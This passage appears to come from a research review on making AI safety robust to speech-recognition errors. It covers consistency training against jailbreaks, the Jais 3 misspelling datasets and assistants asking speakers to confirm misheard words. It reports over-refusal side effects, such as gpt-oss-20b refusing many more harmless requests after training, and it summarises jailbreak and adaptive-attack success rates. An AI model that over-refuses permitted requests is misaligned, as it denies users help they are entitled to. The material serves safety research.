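Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. Training reduces this difference, so the model learns to avoid words it would have been unlikely to use after the clean prompt.

On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the two methods did about equally well. Success rates of 32–38% fell to between 0% and 4% with saved replies and to 0% or 1% with the newer method. The gap widened when an attacking model learned to break each defence. Attacks then succeeded in about 12% and 4% of cases against two Qwen models trained on saved replies, compared with 0% and 1% after the newer training. (The paper's abstract implies a higher average for saved replies than its results section does.)

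The methods differed more in their side effects. After training on saved replies, gpt-oss-20b refused many more harmless requests, and its accuracy fell below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. The newer method preserved much more of that accuracy. Han and colleagues measured over-refusal in a separate experiment, which taught models to mention safety risks. Two of the three models did at least as well as before on harmless questions, while Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

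Consistency training can change a model's refusals even when the training examples have nothing to do with refusing. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports experiments that trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. The model initially refused 49% of 179 ClearHarm requests. Training on replies raised that rate to 87%, while three methods that matched internal activity lowered it to between 34% and 39%. Training a model only on harmless transcripts to improve its understanding of speech could therefore change its refusals by accident, so developers should measure refusals before and after.

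Consistency training for classifiers needs one target score for all versions of a text. Pinneri and Louizos choose a cautious target based on how the scores are spread, on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is close to the less safe majority. If a few score much less safe than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are spread evenly, it is the 40th.

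This rule could go wrong with transcripts. If five recognisers transcribe one harmful request and only one gets the key word right, the accurate transcript would be the unsafe outlier, and the rule would move the target towards "safe". AudioGuard avoids this by keeping the original label. The paraphrase training also reduced calibration error, the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, by up to 40%. Accurate confidence is useful to a system that has to decide when to ask the speaker a question.

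### Misspelt questions in Jais 3

A model trained to be consistent still has to infer what garbled text means. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on six open Arabic models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, describes two sets of training examples for this. One set teaches a model to answer the intended question when it can be worked out, and the other teaches it to ask for clarification when it can't. Both sets contain typed text, but some of the errors closely resemble speech recognition errors.

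The developers made the first set after native speakers had tested an earlier Jais model with corrupted questions. The model nearly always recovered the meaning unless the error produced another real word. When a one-letter change turned "fasting" (*al-siyām*) into "the hunter" (*al-sayyād*) in a question about the physical benefits of fasting, the model explained the benefits of hunting. Speech recognisers make the same kind of error when they transcribe "lock" as "log".

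Native speakers wrote 1,392 starting prompts. Of these, 893 had false premises or misspellings, including wrong letters, words run together and dialect mixed into standard Arabic. The other 499 were moral or practical dilemmas. Gemma 4 generated five variants of each prompt, and 6,000 prompts remained after the developers removed near-duplicates. Gemma then answered each prompt once, writing out its reasoning for half of them. Three other models judged whether each answer addressed the intended question and rejected 14.5% of the answers. That left 5,131 examples, and a manual check of 100 found 97 correct.

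These examples made up 0.007% of the text in the fine-tuning stage, and the developers do not report their separate effect. Jais 3 also has a different base model from its predecessor, so any improvement in reading misspelt questions could have come from that change.

The second set covers misspellings with several plausible corrections. For example, in a question comparing start-ups in Riyadh and "Duba", "Duba" could be a misspelling of Dubai or the correct name of a Saudi city. Other ambiguities involved acronyms, technical terms and version numbers. Gemma generated 12,619 such prompts across 26 fields, half in English and half in Arabic. The developers kept 10,000 and had Gemma answer each one twice, with and without reasoning.

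Not all of these 20,000 answers ask a question. Gemma was instructed to assume the most likely reading where that was safe, and to ask where a wrong guess could make the answer unhelpful. The developers left the whole set out of the final training run because the final model no longer had the weakness, though they give no figures for this. Recent models may learn to ask without special examples, but this isn't evidence that the examples work.

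Neither set was designed for harmful requests, and the first could be risky for them because it rewards a model for repairing a question and then answering it. If a model corrects "log" to "lock" in "pick the log on my neighbours door", it has recovered a request for help with a burglary and should then refuse. Training examples for transcripts should therefore include harmful requests that the model repairs and declines.

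For another part of the Jais 3 training data, the developers took 1,761 religious and regional prompts that an earlier model had answered badly and had twelve variants written for each. Some were disguised versions that the model should still refuse, and others were harmless questions on the same subject that it should answer. Two judge models from different families had to approve every reply. A developer could build transcript examples the same way, with harmful and harmless requests that contain the same misheard words.

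### Asking what the speaker said

A question is most useful when one plausible reading of a transcript is harmful and another is not. The rule for robots in the previous discussion of misheard instructions compared acting with asking, but a chat assistant can also refuse. Let h be the probability that the speaker asked for something harmful, H the cost of helping with it, R the cost of refusing a harmless request, and κ the cost of a question. If the speaker's reply settles what they said, the expected costs are hH for answering, (1 − h)R for refusing and κ for asking. Asking is the cheapest choice when

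κ / H < h < 1 − κ / R

With the invented values H = 10, R = 1 and κ = 0.1, the assistant should ask whenever h is between 1% and 90%. It should refuse immediately only when it is nearly certain that the request is harmful.

An assistant should ask the speaker to confirm any doubtful words, then judge the confirmed request as it would judge a typed one. Someone who wants help with a crime can lie in reply, but this matters less if the assistant asks what they said instead of why they want to know. For example, a burglar who claims to have said "log" gets an answer about logs, while one who claims to own the house might get the instructions he wanted.

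Asking users about their purpose can still help when a harmless request sounds dangerous. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether a model that has refused a request becomes helpful again once the user explains a harmless intention. It also cites earlier findings that models often ignore such context, in which case asking for it would help little.

The assistant also has to identify which words are doubtful, which the transcript alone often does not show. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, used information from inside the recogniser. They trained a small scorer on conversations recorded by both distant and close microphones, to identify words that the recogniser would have got right from a clearer recording. When the scorer finds a doubtful stretch, the system quotes the words on either side and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. A language model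 then changes only that stretch of the transcript.

When set so that 70% of the word pieces it flagged were real errors, the scorer still found only 10% to 49% of the errors in four collections of conversations. On recordings of meetings, where about 30% of words were wrong at first, repetition removed 16% of the errors when the reply came from a close microphone and 23% when it came from a synthetic voice. That took about five interruptions a minute, which few people would accept. An assistant that asked only about words that affect whether a request is harmful would interrupt much less often.

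The system is designed to ignore errors that a clear repetition would not fix. Some of these matter a great deal for safety, such as errors on drug names that are unfamiliar to the recogniser. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes words that were unclear in the audio from words that are unfamiliar to the recogniser. Its system asks the speaker to repeat unclear words or find a quieter place, and to explain or spell unfamiliar ones. With up to three rounds of questions, this reduced the word error rate by up to 31% and improved performance on later tasks by up to 19%.

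The detector for unfamiliar words found 70% of the errors in financial speech but only 48% in accented English. In the main tests, a language model wrote the speakers' replies and a single clear synthetic voice read them out, whatever accent the original speaker had. With a real accent, spelling the word may work better than repeating it.

Parashar and colleagues warn that people whose accents are rare in training data may face more interruptions, but have not measured this burden. Those people would still have a way to make themselves understood, which a flat refusal does not give them.
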